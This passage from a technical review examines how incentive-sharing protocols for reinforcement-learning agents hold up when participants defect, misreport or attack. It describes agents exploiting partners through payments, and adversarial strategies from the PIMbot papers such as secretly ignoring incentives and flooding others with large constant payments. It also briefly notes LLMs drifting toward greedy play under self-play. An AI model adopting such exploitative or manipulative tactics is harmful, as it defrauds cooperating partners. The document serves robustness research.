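# How well incentive-sharing protocols keep learning agents cooperating when some participants defect, lie or attack

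## Social dilemmas, learning agents and payments between them

An incentive-sharing protocol is a set of rules by which learning agents send each other rewards or penalties during training. Each agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Researchers design these protocols for situations in which all the agents end up worse off if each does what is best for itself. They also call the approach peer incentivization, and mention self-driving cars, electricity grids and networked devices as settings where separately owned systems might need it.

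Several of these protocols produce cooperation in simulation when every participant follows the rules. But an agent may keep acting selfishly, skip steps that lower its own reward, send false values, or use the payments to exploit the others. How much cooperation remains then depends on the details of each protocol, which draw on a few ideas from game theory and machine learning.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

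A social dilemma is a situation in which individual and collective rationality conflict. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the payoff R. If both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

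T > R > P > S.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) identify two motives to defect in this ordering. Greed is T > R, which means that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating. Fear is P > S, which means that the same is true against a defector. Defecting is therefore the better reply to either choice, so two players who reason this way both receive P, although they would both have received R by cooperating. For repeated play, game theorists add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

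Most work on these protocols uses the payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, which will serve as the running example. The row player receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

An agent earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. But efficiency, the sum of both agents' rewards from the game, falls from −2 when both cooperate to −3 when one defects and −4 when both do.

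### Why agents that learn from their own reward defect

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent acts, receives a reward, sees how the state of its environment has changed, and acts again. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, that maximises its expected sum of discounted rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1.

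Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After playing for a while, the agent compares the total reward that followed each action with the total it had expected. It then shifts its parameters to make actions that turned out better than expected slightly more probable and those that turned out worse slightly less probable. The shift for each action is proportional to (G − b) ∇ log π(a), where G is the discounted reward that followed action a, b is the expected amount, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action. No other agent's reward appears in the formula. An agent that applies it only to its own reward from the task is a naive learner.

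The running example shows where this leads. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. As an agent raises its own probability of cooperating, its expected reward per round changes at the rate

p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P).

Greed makes the first term negative, and fear makes the second negative. With the payoffs in the running example, they sum to −1 for any p. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the corresponding learning step for agents that can pay each other. With payments set to zero, this step lowers the probability of cooperation by α/(1 − γ) at every update, where α is the learning rate (calculated from the published rule, not measured in an experiment). The partner's probability falls in the same way until both reach zero.

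Experiments mostly agree. Phan, Sommer and colleagues ran naive learners 20 times on the repeated game in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), and the learners converged to mutual defection, which is less efficient than choosing at random. Large language models behave similarly under this kind of training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in several dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models' rewards started above the greedy level and drifted down towards it.

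Part of the trouble, as Du and colleagues explain, is that when one agent improves, the others' environment changes. A naive learner adapts to that change but ignores how its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns next.

The calculation above is limited because it treats the policy as one fixed probability. An agent that sees the previous round can make its cooperation depend on what its partner did, so a partner that defects may lose later cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the condition for this loss to be large enough. In its game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff against a given partner only if that partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects, by a margin larger than c/b.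 The running example is the same game with b = 2 and c = 1, after subtracting 2 from every payoff, so the margin there must exceed 50 percentage points.

Few populations keep up that much reciprocity while they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies and a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of one half. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely, it approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and, at this ratio, forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating until the population reached a state in which reciprocity was advantageous. For two players, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise maps regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full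 defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. Mutual defection is therefore the usual but not inevitable result for naive learners, so a fair test of a protocol compares it with naive learners under the same settings.

### Learning from a shaped reward

Incentive-sharing protocols change the reward an agent learns from and leave its learning method unchanged. The environment reward is what the agent earns from the task itself. The shaped reward is the environment reward plus or minus the protocol's adjustment. Altmann and colleagues describe the shaped reward as replacing the environment reward in the record the agent learns from. Because this substitution happens before learning starts, it works with policy gradients or any other reinforcement-learning method.

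In the running example, a small payment can be enough to make agents cooperate. Suppose an agent receives a payment x for each cooperation and y for each defection. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, its probability of cooperating now moves in the direction of x − y − 1, so it rises when x exceeds y by more than 1. With x = 1.5 and y = 0, cooperating yields 0.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against a defector, while defecting still yields 0 and −2, so a selfish agent does better by cooperating in both cases.

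The protocols differ in what the agents send. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), from Yang and colleagues, each agent makes one-way payments and learns how large they should be. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), from Phan and colleagues, agents exchange tokens of fixed size and can answer a token with an objection. In DRIVE, from Altmann and colleagues, agents report their rewards and send back differences. Many such protocols, including MATE, lack budget balance, meaning that they create the reward they hand out instead of deducting it from the sender. A sender can therefore hand out rewards freely.

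MATE and DRIVE also need a way for an agent to judge whether things are going well for it. Both use the temporal-difference residual, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent's own estimate predicted:

residual = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the step's reward, and V is the agent's value function, its learned estimate of the discounted reward still to come. Suppose an agent has settled into mutual cooperation and expects a reward of −1 in every future round. With γ = 0.95, V is −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. Another round of mutual cooperation matches that prediction, so the residual is −1 − 19 + 20 = 0. If V is unchanged, the residual is +1 when only the agent defects and −2 when only its partner does. In MATE and DRIVE, an agent opens an exchange with its neighbours only when its residual is zero or higher. The neighbours receive the message but cannot see or check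 the estimate behind it.

### Four test worlds

The simplest test is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents play the running example repeatedly. Each agent sees both moves from the previous round. Phan and colleagues use episodes of 150 rounds, as do Altmann and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues use episodes of 5.

In Coin, two or four agents, each with its own colour, share a small grid with one coin of a random colour. Any agent that picks up the coin gets +1, but if the coin matches another agent's colour, that other agent gets −2. Agents therefore cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. After each pickup, a new coin appears elsewhere. An agent can tell whether a coin matches its own colour but cannot tell the other colours apart, so in the four-agent version it does not know whom it harms.

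Altmann and colleagues show that two-agent Coin is a Prisoner's Dilemma if one of the agents picks up a coin at every step. Mutual cooperation gives each agent R = 0.5 per step, and mutual defection gives P = 0. They report T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, but these are on twice the scale of R and P. Recalculating from the rules gives T = 0.75 and S = −0.25. The order T > R > P > S holds either way.

In Harvest, 6 or 12 agents collect apples for +1 each and lose 0.01 per time step. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, but if the agents take the last one, none grow back before the episode ends. Each agent can also fire a beam that freezes another for 25 steps. This doesn't directly reduce the victim's reward, but it removes a competitor. Each agent sees only the 7 × 7 area around it, and in MATE and DRIVE it exchanges messages only with agents inside that area. In Coin, everyone exchanges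 messages with everyone, so a single bad participant can reach the whole group.

Altmann and colleagues measured average payoffs in a two-agent Harvest and found T ≈ 0.9, R ≈ 0.3, P ≈ 0.06 and S ≈ −0.01. These are again in the right order, but they fail the extra condition for repeated games because 2R (0.6) is less than T + S (0.89). On these figures, one agent that freezes the other and harvests alone produces a larger total than two restrained agents, so a high total in this small version of Harvest would not by itself prove cooperation.

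In Escape Room, N agents start in a room with a lever and a door that opens only while at least M of them pull the lever. Each agent that pulls gets a reward of −1. An agent that goes through the open door gets +10 and ends the episode, while changing position without enough pullers gives −1. With two agents and one required puller, the best total reward is 9, made up of +10 for the agent that leaves and −1 for the agent that pulls. Staying put gives 0, so no agent has a selfish reason to pull. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that plain policy-gradient agents either stayed where they were or headed for the closed door. A payment from the agent that leaves to the agent that pulls would solve the problem, which makes Escape Room a natural test for one-way payments.

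### Acting, sending and learning

A participant in an incentive-sharing protocol acts in the task, sends messages or payments, and learns from what it receives. It can behave well in one of these respects and badly in another. In one negotiation game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the trained models told each other honestly what they held and then proposed to take all the coins for themselves. A test of only one kind of misbehaviour may therefore reveal little about the others.

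A defector takes the selfish action in the task, whether or not it follows the protocol. For example, a red agent in Coin might pick up blue coins but still send every message the protocol requires and learn from every penalty. The protocols are designed to handle this kind of defector, which should gradually stop defecting.

A protocol deviator skips or ignores steps of the protocol. Phan and colleagues tested an agent that sends requests and answers its neighbours as the protocol requires but leaves their replies out of its own shaped reward, so their objections have no effect on what it learns. The neighbours can't detect this from its messages, because the deviation happens entirely inside its own learning.

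A misreporter sends false values through the protocol. Suppose two agents in DRIVE have always cooperated and earned −1 per round. When one reports its reward, the other should reply with the difference between its own average and that report, which is 0. A misreporter replies −2, as though it had earned −3 per round. By the published rule, its honest partner's shaped reward drops from −1 to −3, which lowers the reward the partner learns to associate with cooperating. This is again a calculation, not an experimental result.

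An adversary sets out to exploit or harm the others and may use any of these routes. It may also do so within the rules. In Coin, for example, an attacker could make genuine payments to the other agents for staying away from the coins, then collect them all itself. Yang and colleagues raised this kind of concern about their own method in 2020 and left open how to stop an agent from misusing its payments to exploit others. Unlike a merely selfish agent, which stops misbehaving when it no longer benefits, an agent intent on harm may continue at a loss.

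One agent can belong to several of these categories. Honest faults fall outside all of them. For example, messages get lost, and an agent early in training may send a request at the wrong moment because its value estimate is poor. Phan and colleagues test lost messages separately from deviation, by making each attempt to send or receive fail at random with a probability of up to 80%. A neighbour cannot tell a single lost message from a withheld one. Over many rounds the patterns differ, because random failures affect welcome and unwelcome messages alike, while a selfish deviator drops the ones that would lower its own reward. But a protocol that penalises every missing message will also penalise honest agents with bad connections.

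## One-way payments and the agents that exploit them

The simplest incentive-sharing protocol gives each agent one extra action, which sends a reward to another agent. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a version of Harvest with 10 agents. Besides moving, collecting apples and freezing each other, agents could fire a "gifting beam" that split a reward of 1 equally among all the agents in its range. They had to learn when to give by trial and error.

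The tests compared three ways of funding the gifts. In the zero-sum version, a gift of 1 immediately reduces the giver's reward by 1, so the protocol has budget balance. With a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 per episode without reducing its own reward. With a replenishable budget, an agent starts with nothing to give and gains 1 unit for every 2 apples it collects. It cannot keep that budget for itself, so giving again leaves its own reward intact and adds new reward to the system.

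Only zero-sum gifting helped much. Agents without gifts stripped the field of apples during a long collapse, roughly from episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, and both budget versions collapsed in the same way. The zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes sooner. The main reason was probably their early practice at freezing other agents, rather than generosity. Agents choose many actions at random early in training, so the zero-sum agents kept giving by accident and losing reward. Lupu and Precup believe that these agents learned to freeze whoever stood in front of them to avoid this loss. By the time apples became scarce, they were already accurate with the freezing beam and could use it to limit the number of active harvesters. When the researchers disabled both beams, all the trained agents eventually harvested greedily, although the zero-sum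 agents took longer to do so.

Gifting itself died out in all three versions. An agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none. The agents in this test could not tell each other apart, so they could not reserve gifts for those who returned them. Lupu and Precup concluded that lasting generosity requires a way to identify "cheaters".

In the same year, Yang and colleagues described another problem, this one with timing. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, but it changes the receiver's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the giver learns from the loss but not from the later benefit. When Yang's team added payment actions to policy-gradient agents in Escape Room, some groups solved the game, but results varied widely between runs.

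Gifting also did poorly in later tests on social dilemmas. In 2024, Phan and colleagues found that the zero-sum and replenishable-budget versions both ended in mutual defection in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and did worse than random play in four-agent Coin. Gifting may be better suited to games that already have a good equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses zero-sum gifts to make agents more likely to reach the best of several equilibria, whereas the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection.

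Researchers have also changed how agents give. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward between itself and the others according to the relationship it infers with each of them. It can therefore give less to a cheater. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) keeps the original zero-sum and fixed-budget rules but makes giving a separate yes-or-no choice, so an agent can act and give in the same step.

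### How LIO learns what to pay

LIO, the method of Yang and colleagues, deals with the delay by separating payments from ordinary actions. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the other agents have just done, and outputs a payment for each of them. A payment can range from 0 to a fixed maximum (3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in Escape Room).

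Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its shaped reward, using the policy-gradient rule.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

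The fourth step is what distinguishes LIO from gifting. Let η stand for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ_j for the policy parameters of agent j after its update, and J_i for agent i's expected environment reward in the second episode. Before costs, agent i changes η in the direction

Σ_j (∇_η θ_j)ᵀ ∇_θ_j J_i.

The first factor measures how a change in the payments would have changed agent j's policy. Agent i can calculate it because agent j's update follows a known formula that includes the payment. The second factor measures how a change in agent j's policy would affect agent i's reward, and agent i estimates this factor from the second episode. Agent i multiplies the two to find which payments would have taught agent j to act in ways that raise agent i's reward.

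The basic version of this calculation requires each agent to know the others' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which an agent estimates each partner's policy from its actions and simulates the partner's next update. This version solved Escape Room more slowly, and its agents still need to know their partners' observations and rewards. Both versions assume that the receiver learns from what it receives. If a protocol deviator leaves payments out of its shaped reward, the first factor is in reality zero, but the giver will still calculate a positive effect.

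The cost in the fourth step is a small weight multiplied by the discounted sum of the payments. It affects only the incentive function, because the policy does not set the payments. The policy therefore learns as though payments were free. The weight is hard to choose. If it is too large, payments shrink to zero before agents learn what the payments do, and if it is zero, agents may make large payments for no purpose. Yang and colleagues found that weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, but they set the weight to zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

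### A worked example in the Prisoner's Dilemma

We can follow this process by hand in the running example. As before, x is the payment for cooperating and y is the payment for defecting. Suppose both agents begin with a 50% probability of cooperating and no payments. Both learning rates are 0.001 and γ is 0.99, as in the original experiments.

In the second step, the receiver's probability of cooperating changes by

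0.001/(1 − 0.99) × (x − y − 1) = 0.1 × (x − y − 1).

With no payments, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The giver then calculates what a larger x would have achieved. One more unit would have raised the partner's probability of cooperating by 0.1. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 per round to the giver, which gets −1 instead of −3 if it cooperates and 0 instead of −2 if it defects. The extra unit would have gained the giver 0.2 per round, or 20 over the discounted future. The giver multiplies this by the learning rate of 0.001 and raises x by 0.02. The same calculation would lower y, but y is already at its minimum of zero.

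Repeating these steps gives the following values, which are calculated from the published update rule and do not come from an experiment:

| Updates | Payment for cooperating | Partner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 70 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 83 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

Cooperation disappears at first because the payment is far too small, and it returns once the payment exceeds 1. Both agents do the same, so they end up cooperating. Real agents must estimate these effects from the rounds they play, and a partner that never cooperates gives them no data for the estimate. LIO therefore makes every agent choose some actions at random, less often as training goes on.

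Yang and colleagues proved that two agents using the exact rule converge to mutual cooperation in this game. In 20 runs with estimated gradients, pairs came close to the best total of −2 per round.

This success depends partly on the free payments. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, deducted each payment from the giver's reward. For two agents that start out identical, they proved that lasting cooperation is guaranteed if

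α(R − S)/(1 − γ) ≥ 1,

where α is the policy learning rate. If the left side is below 1, the probability of cooperating does not converge to 1. The left side is what the giver gains from the partner's next update by paying one more unit, and the right side is the unit itself. In the running example, α must be at least 0.005. The worked example used 0.001, so the giver would gain 0.2 for each extra unit it paid to a partner that always cooperates, and it would start cutting its payments.

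Paying would still be worthwhile in the long run, since a little more than 1 per round buys cooperation worth 2. LIO doesn't account for this because it calculates only one learning update ahead. Yang and colleagues listed longer-term effects as an open problem and suggested calculating through several of the receiver's updates at once.

### Who works and who collects

In Escape Room, LIO agents learned to divide the work, with some pulling the lever while another went through the door and paid them. The total reward approached its maximum, which was 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents when two had to pull. The agents at the lever learned to pay almost nothing to the one that went through the door, because paying it had a cost and brought them no benefit.

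Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Agents get +1 for each apple they collect and nothing for cleaning, so each would rather collect while the other cleans. Over 5 runs on each of two maps, one of the two LIO agents specialised in cleaning, and the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total reward was close to that of a centrally controlled pair trained to maximise it.

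Efficiency does not show whether the cleaner received enough to make its work worthwhile, because the total reward is the same whether the cleaner is paid well or not at all.

### Exploitation within the rules

In the original experiments, Yang and colleagues matched a LIO agent with a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learner added the payments to its reward but could not make any itself. It learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, for a total of about −3 per round. In the terms of the worked example, the LIO agent raises x until its partner cooperates, but nobody pays the LIO agent, so it stops cooperating. It then earns 0 per round, and its partner earns −3 + x, which is more than the −2 of mutual defection if x is above 1 and less if x is below 1.

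Once the partner cooperates reliably, the giver has a reason to let the payment drop, because further payments add little to its environment reward but still count in the cost term. A partner that kept learning would then gradually return to defection, with its probability of cooperating falling by 0.02 per update at x = 0.8. But an agent that has almost stopped exploring rarely tries defecting, so it may not learn that cooperating is no longer worthwhile.

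Yang and colleagues saw this in a version of Escape Room in which only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The first agent used LIO, and the second was a policy-gradient learner. The pair's total came close to the maximum of 9, but even with its payments included, the agent at the lever averaged less than the 0 it would have earned by staying put. According to the researchers, the payments did not have to keep offsetting the penalty for moving, because the second agent had formed its habit early and was exploring less and less.

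The receiver has little protection. LIO assumes that agents cannot reject a payment, and Phan and colleagues point out that neither Gifting nor LIO lets agents respond or penalise anyone. An agent that is losing out can stop paying others, but it cannot make negative payments.

This matters even more in Coin, where one agent's gain can directly harm another. In the two-agent version, Phan and colleagues compared LIO with LOLA, an earlier method whose agents influence each other's learning through their moves instead of payments. The two methods were similarly efficient, but LIO agents picked up coins of their own colour less often. Phan and colleagues concluded that one LIO agent mostly collected all the coins while paying the other to stay away.

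That conclusion is an inference from group averages, and one agent cannot have taken every coin in every run. Each matching coin adds 1 to the total, and each mismatched coin subtracts 1 (+1 for the collector, −2 for the other agent). If one agent took every coin, about half would match and the total would be close to zero. LIO's total was higher, so either the second agent still collected some of its own coins or the takeover happened only in some of the 20 runs. Where it happened, the excluded agent lost an average of 1 for every coin its partner took. LIO could pay it up to 2 per step in this test, which might have more than covered the loss. The published measures leave out payments, so they don't show whether the excluded agent gained overall.

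In all of these cases, the agents followed the protocol exactly. Yang and colleagues, who had warned of such misuse, suggested looking for solutions in research on reward tampering, in which agents interfere with the source of a reward instead of earning it.

### Letting agents refuse

A master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh took up the problem a year later. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined exploitation by comparing two training runs:

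exploitation = max(0, G_independent − G_LIO).

G_independent is the agent's return when all agents learn from their environment rewards alone. G_LIO is its return under LIO, including payments. An agent is exploited if it would have earned more if nobody had paid anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the naive partner's exploitation would be 1 − x per round when x is below 1, and zero otherwise.

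Measured exploitation depends on how much independent learners earn. In the standard Escape Room, they both go to the closed door and get −1. An agent that pulls the lever without being paid also gets −1, so its measured exploitation is zero. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, and independent learners then stayed put and earned 0. Two LIO agents still learned to cooperate in the modified game, but one took the whole reward from the door while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped.

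The proposed remedy was to give agents an extra action that rejects incoming payments. The sender still loses the payment if it is rejected, which should encourage it to make better offers. This stopped the exploitation, but both agents also stopped cooperating and went back to staying put and earning 0.

The update rules suggest why. Since LIO payments are never negative, rejecting one cannot raise the receiver's shaped reward in that step. Rejection benefits the receiver only if the sender later offers more, and the gifting experiments showed that ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at detecting such delayed effects. The receiver also learns nothing from a payment it rejects, so the sender loses its means of encouraging cooperation. Chelărescu suggested that receivers should learn when to reject the way LIO agents learn what to pay, by calculating the effect on the other side's learning,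 but did not test this.

In Cleanup, the imbalance was reversed. The cleaner reached a return of +100, while the agent that collected the apples and paid for the cleaning fell to −60. Independent learners earned about +5 each. When the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating, and the two never reached a stable arrangement. Their combined return was still higher than that of independent learners, at 40 instead of 10, so an evaluation based only on efficiency would have missed the collector's loss.

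LIO's cost term probably explains the overpaying. Chelărescu subtracted payments from the sender's return but kept LIO's standard settings, in which the cost weight for Cleanup is 0.0001. The collector's incentive function therefore treated a payment of 1 as a loss of 0.0001, and its policy did not count the payment.

### Whether the learned payments last

Payments might at least be dependable once agents have learned them. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested this in Cleanup by varying three parts of the set-up:

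- They examined whether LIO needs helpful assumptions built into its incentive function. The original Cleanup experiments contained one, since the incentive function received a signal showing which agents had used their cleaning beam.
- They randomised the agents' starting positions, with an option to give the agents unequal power to pay.
- They froze the incentive functions after training and reset the agents' exploration, so that the agents had to cope with payment rules that no longer adapted.

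LIO was sensitive to these settings. The researchers also concluded that it does not reliably produce payments that keep the system stable once the payments are fixed. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to train a system, check it and then leave it alone.

The original experiments point to a possible cause. Yang and colleagues periodically tested an apple collector's incentive function on three scripted partners: one that cleaned, one that fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one that only moved around in the river. For much of training, the collector paid far more for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses too. By then its real partner almost always cleaned successfully, so the incentive function had few failures to learn from. A frozen copy from that stage would pay the wrong amounts to a partner that had started exploring again.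 In Escape Room, agents kept their payments accurate by continuing to explore, but every exploratory move risks breaking cooperation.

Frozen incentives can still help agents learn. *IQ-Flow* (2023) uses an incentive mechanism that is separate from the learning agents. In two-agent Cleanup, new agents learned much faster with a pretrained, frozen version of it than with a reward shared equally between them. The problem may therefore come from payment rules that self-interested agents learn alongside one another, where each agent fits its rule to its partner's current habits and gains by paying as little as those habits allow.

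## Deliberate attacks on learned payments

The LIO agents described so far exploited their partners as a by-product of raising their own reward. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) placed one deliberately manipulative adversary among honest LIO agents, with one of four strategies: ignore the payments it receives, do nothing, learn to lower its own reward, or send everyone a large constant payment. An extended version, also called *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added a controller that combines payments and actions.

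The researchers tested the four strategies mainly in Escape Room, with 10 runs per environment. They used three versions of the game: two agents with one puller needed, four agents with two needed, and four agents with three needed. They also used the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the running example. Both papers show many results only as curves, so few exact values are available.

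### Ignoring payments while still sending them

In the attack that Nikkhoo and colleagues call partial communication, the adversary leaves the payments it receives out of its shaped reward:

r_adversary = r_environment.

The attacking agent still trains its incentive function as usual and keeps sending incentives to the others, which makes it a protocol deviator that aims to maximize its earnings from the task. It only has to change its own learning code, and because its partners cannot see that code, they keep sending it incentives.

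The adversary earned more than the honest agents in both games, but the group also solved Escape Room sooner. It reached the best total after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two agents, and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four agents and two pullers.

Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to stability. Honest LIO agents constantly adjust to each other's changing payments, while an agent that ignores payments gives the others a fixed target. They report that this effect was consistent in versions with enough spare agents, but the larger speed-up came from the two-agent game, which has no spare agents. A simpler explanation is that the attack settles which agent pulls the lever. Two identical LIO agents have to work this out, but an agent that ignores payments has no reason to pull it, so the honest agent has the job from the start.

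In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the adversary reached its maximum reward, which with these payoffs means that it defected while its partner cooperated. The pair's total was then −3 per round, instead of the −2 they would get from mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues had seen the same outcome when they paired a LIO agent with a naive learner. In Escape Room, however, one agent has to do the unrewarded work in any case, so the takeover does not lower the group's total reward. An evaluator who looked only at speed and total reward in that game would rate the group with the adversary above the honest group.

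### Doing nothing

In the next attack, the adversary stays put to stop the group from finishing, which any participant can do. The reward formula does not change, because the adversary no longer learns a policy.

No group escaped in the two-agent game or in the four-agent game with three pullers. With two pullers, the four-agent group still got out. This pattern follows from the rules of the game. With N agents and M pullers needed, at least M + 1 agents must take part, so the group can tolerate k idle agents only if

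N ≥ M + 1 + k.

The two versions that failed need every agent to take part, so they would fail under any payment protocol. These zeros therefore show little about LIO, except that its payments cannot change the behavior of an agent that does not learn from them.

Nikkhoo and colleagues write that the four-agent group with two pullers still reached the optimal total reward. This is hard to reconcile with the original rules, under which two agents can leave together while the other two pull, for a total of 18. If one agent stays put, the best total is 8. At least one agent still gets out, but by this calculation the group loses more than half of the possible reward.

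### Learning to lower one's own reward

In the "reverse policy" attack, the adversary flips the sign of everything it learns from:

r_adversary = −(r_environment + payments received).

Again, the attacker needs control only over its own learning. The results in Escape Room matched those for the idle agent. Success fell to zero when every agent was needed, but the four-agent group with two pullers still escaped.

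Nikkhoo and colleagues describe this adversary as minimising the collective reward, but their formula minimises only the adversary's own reward. In Escape Room, the two goals largely coincide, since the adversary does worst when it keeps moving around and nobody leaves. The goals differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always earns an agent 1 less than defecting, so an agent that tries to lower its own reward begins by cooperating.

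The honest partner's payments would then end the cooperation it already had by turning the adversary into a defector. With the settings of the worked example for LIO, the adversary's probability of cooperating changes by −0.1 × (x − y − 1) per update, where x and y are the payments for cooperating and defecting. This probability rises from 0.5 to 1 within six updates. Meanwhile, the honest partner raises x by 0.02 per update, because it assumes that higher payments produce more cooperation. Once x passes 1, after about 50 updates, each further increase makes the adversary cooperate less, and by update 83 it always defects. These figures are calculated from the published rule and are not experimental results.

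### A large constant payment

The fourth strategy attacks through the payments themselves. The adversary ignores what the others do and sends each of them the same amount C at every step. An honest agent then learns from

r = r_environment + payments from others + C.

Nikkhoo and colleagues set C to 50 in Escape Room, more than an agent can earn from any action in the game. LIO's own incentive function cannot produce more than 2 per step, so the adversary has to bypass it, and the receivers must accept incentives of any size. The agents sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but their success rate then fell to almost zero.

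According to both papers, this happens because C is so much larger than every other reward that the total is about the same whatever an agent does. The gradient is then zero, so the policy stops changing and the agent stops exploring.

This explanation is wrong as stated. Adding 50 to every reward does not change the differences between the rewards for different actions, and the expected gradient depends only on those differences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the constant raises both x and y by 50, so it cancels out of x − y − 1. If the constant replaces useful payments, the receiver learns as though nobody had paid it.

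The constant can still make learning much noisier. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time. Cooperating earns an average of −2 and defecting an average of −1. After one round, policy gradient changes the probability of cooperating in proportion to the following values, which are again calculated:

| Reward used for learning | Step after cooperating | Step after defecting | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
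| Environment reward only | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| With a constant of 50 | +96 | −98 | −1 |
| With a constant of 50, after subtracting the average reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average is the same in every row, so the constant doesn't change what the agent should learn. But without a baseline (the expected amount b in the policy-gradient formula), each update is huge and depends mostly on which action the agent happened to take. LIO has this problem in both of these games because its policy gradient uses raw returns. A few large updates in one direction could leave an agent almost always repeating an arbitrary action. It would then stop exploring because its updates were too large, not because they were zero.

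Escape Room has another feature that matters more. An episode ends when somebody leaves, or after 5 steps if nobody does, and the payments end with it. With γ = 0.99, an honest agent that stays put for all 5 steps collects

50 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 245.

Leaving on the first step gives it only 10 + 50 = 60, and pulling the lever so that another agent can leave gives −1 + 50 = 49. The constant therefore changes which action is best, because it rewards the honest agents for keeping the door shut. An agent would earn slightly more still by leaving on the last step, but the agents are not told the time. They observe everyone's position and the running total of payments given to the other agents, and at best they can partly infer the time from that total.

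The published result fits this account better than the original one. If the policies had stopped changing, they would have stayed close to their starting point, and a new neural network usually chooses fairly evenly among its actions. Two agents that choose evenly among the three positions have a 2/9 chance of escaping at each step, or about 72% per episode. A fall to almost zero suggests that the agents learned something, most likely to avoid finishing.

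If the receivers clipped their total reward at, say, 10 per step and every episode had the same length, every action would yield exactly 10 and the gradient would be zero. In Escape Room, clipped rewards would still favour delay, because staying put for 5 steps would collect about 49 and leaving at once only 10. Neither paper describes such a ceiling, and the attack relies on receivers that do not check incoming amounts.

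So two of the possible effects, the early end of the payments and the extra noise, apply in Escape Room. Only the noise would remain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where LIO's episodes always last 5 rounds. A simple experiment could separate the two effects by paying the constant for the full 5 steps even after an agent has left. If the agents then started escaping again, noise alone could not explain their earlier failure.

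This attack is also stronger than idling because the payments end early. In the four-agent game with two pullers, three honest agents can escape without the adversary, but if all three gain from delay, none has a reason to try. The attack does not need payments of 50. At LIO's maximum of 2 per step, an agent that stays put collects about 9.8, while one that pulls the lever at once and lets another leave gets 1.

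### A controller that combines payments and actions

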